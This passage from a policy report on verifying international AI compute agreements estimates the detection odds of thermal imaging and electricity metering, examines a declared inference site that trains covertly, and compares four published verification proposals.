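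If the government controls the domestic records, the verifier has to rely mainly on thermal images. Suppose it gets 20 clear images in the quarter, at times the host can't predict, and each has a 70 percent chance of revealing activity if the site is running then. The verifier will almost certainly detect a host that computes continuously. A host that runs the site for a tenth of the quarter can perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 77 percent chance that at least one image reveals it. A single threshold-sized run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 35 hours, and the chance of detecting it is only 20 percent.

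Even these odds overstate the verifier's chances, because satellite orbits are public and a host could pause its servers before each pass. A trustworthy electricity meter would work much better, because thirty-five hours at full load uses about 6 GWh, which would stand out at a site that is supposed to be disconnected.

### An inference site that is training

The third host runs the 100,000 chips it declared at the power it declared, but it uses them to train a model and reports inference. The energy total, heat, water use, satellite images and deliveries all match the report. Each of these signals has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so their combined ratio is also about 1. A verifier would learn nothing about the purpose of the computing by adding more signals of this kind.

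Only the iteration cadence directly contradicts this report, though batch inference can imitate it and batteries can hide it. A grid-connection file that lists AI training as the site's purpose would only be a reason to ask questions.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a way for an honest host to prove its case. The host would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. The verifier would need to inspect the cables and keep watch on them, but wouldn't need to see any code.

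### What the verification proposals rely on

Four major proposals for verifying AI agreements all find some use for outside signals, but they disagree about how much.

Wasil and colleagues give these signals the largest role. They call satellites, energy data, customs records and other methods that need no consent a valuable starting point for finding large AI infrastructure. But they warn that these methods are poor at detecting software violations or determined concealment, and they consider energy monitoring unproven in practice. They think inspections give more robust assurance, but the host country has to agree to them. They also see a practical advantage in satellite images, because governments can show them openly, whereas the source of secret intelligence is often classified.

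*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on people inside the building. Inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. To verify a limit on training, the host would keep a register of what its chips did, the verifier would rerun some of the work, and the host would have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation. According to the proposal, recognizing training from power use would probably be difficult when the host is a well-resourced state. The simulated cadence results from 2026 are more encouraging.

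Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each able to verify compliance without the others. This is the right way to guard against a single cause making several layers fail at once, provided that the layers really are independent. Power sensors inside the data center would help check that the declared jobs account for all the computing, while satellite images are only a supplement. Another layer is intelligence gathering, so the proposal doesn't depend entirely on the host's cooperation.

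In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that states can unilaterally learn the broad shape of each other's computing and power infrastructure, but can't reliably learn what the computers are doing. They therefore consider unilateral methods of limited use for verifying rules about computation. They propose installing special-purpose verification devices in data centers and building a separate data center, checked by both sides, where private data can be analyzed without being exposed.

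None of the four says that outside signals alone could verify a limit on training. The four are not fully independent, since Aaron Scher co-wrote both *Mechanisms* and the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and Baker's. But the inference-site case leads to the same conclusion without relying on any of them.

The proposals differ more on what could work soon. *Mechanisms* says many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, if governments have the political will to give inspectors access. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Much of this gap comes from Harack and colleagues' assumption that states will use AI for secret military and intelligence work and refuse to let inspectors see it, which rules out the easiest substitute for missing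 technology. Baker and colleagues are in between. They expect interviews and whistleblower programs to provide some assurance with little preparation, but they think a host could probably get around the devices on and beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress.

Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so they would verify small sites as well as large ones. *Mechanisms* gives 5,000 chips as an example of a size that might matter. At the example site's power use per chip, 5,000 H100s need less than 9 megawatts, which is too little for anyone to find the site reliably from satellite images or grid registers.
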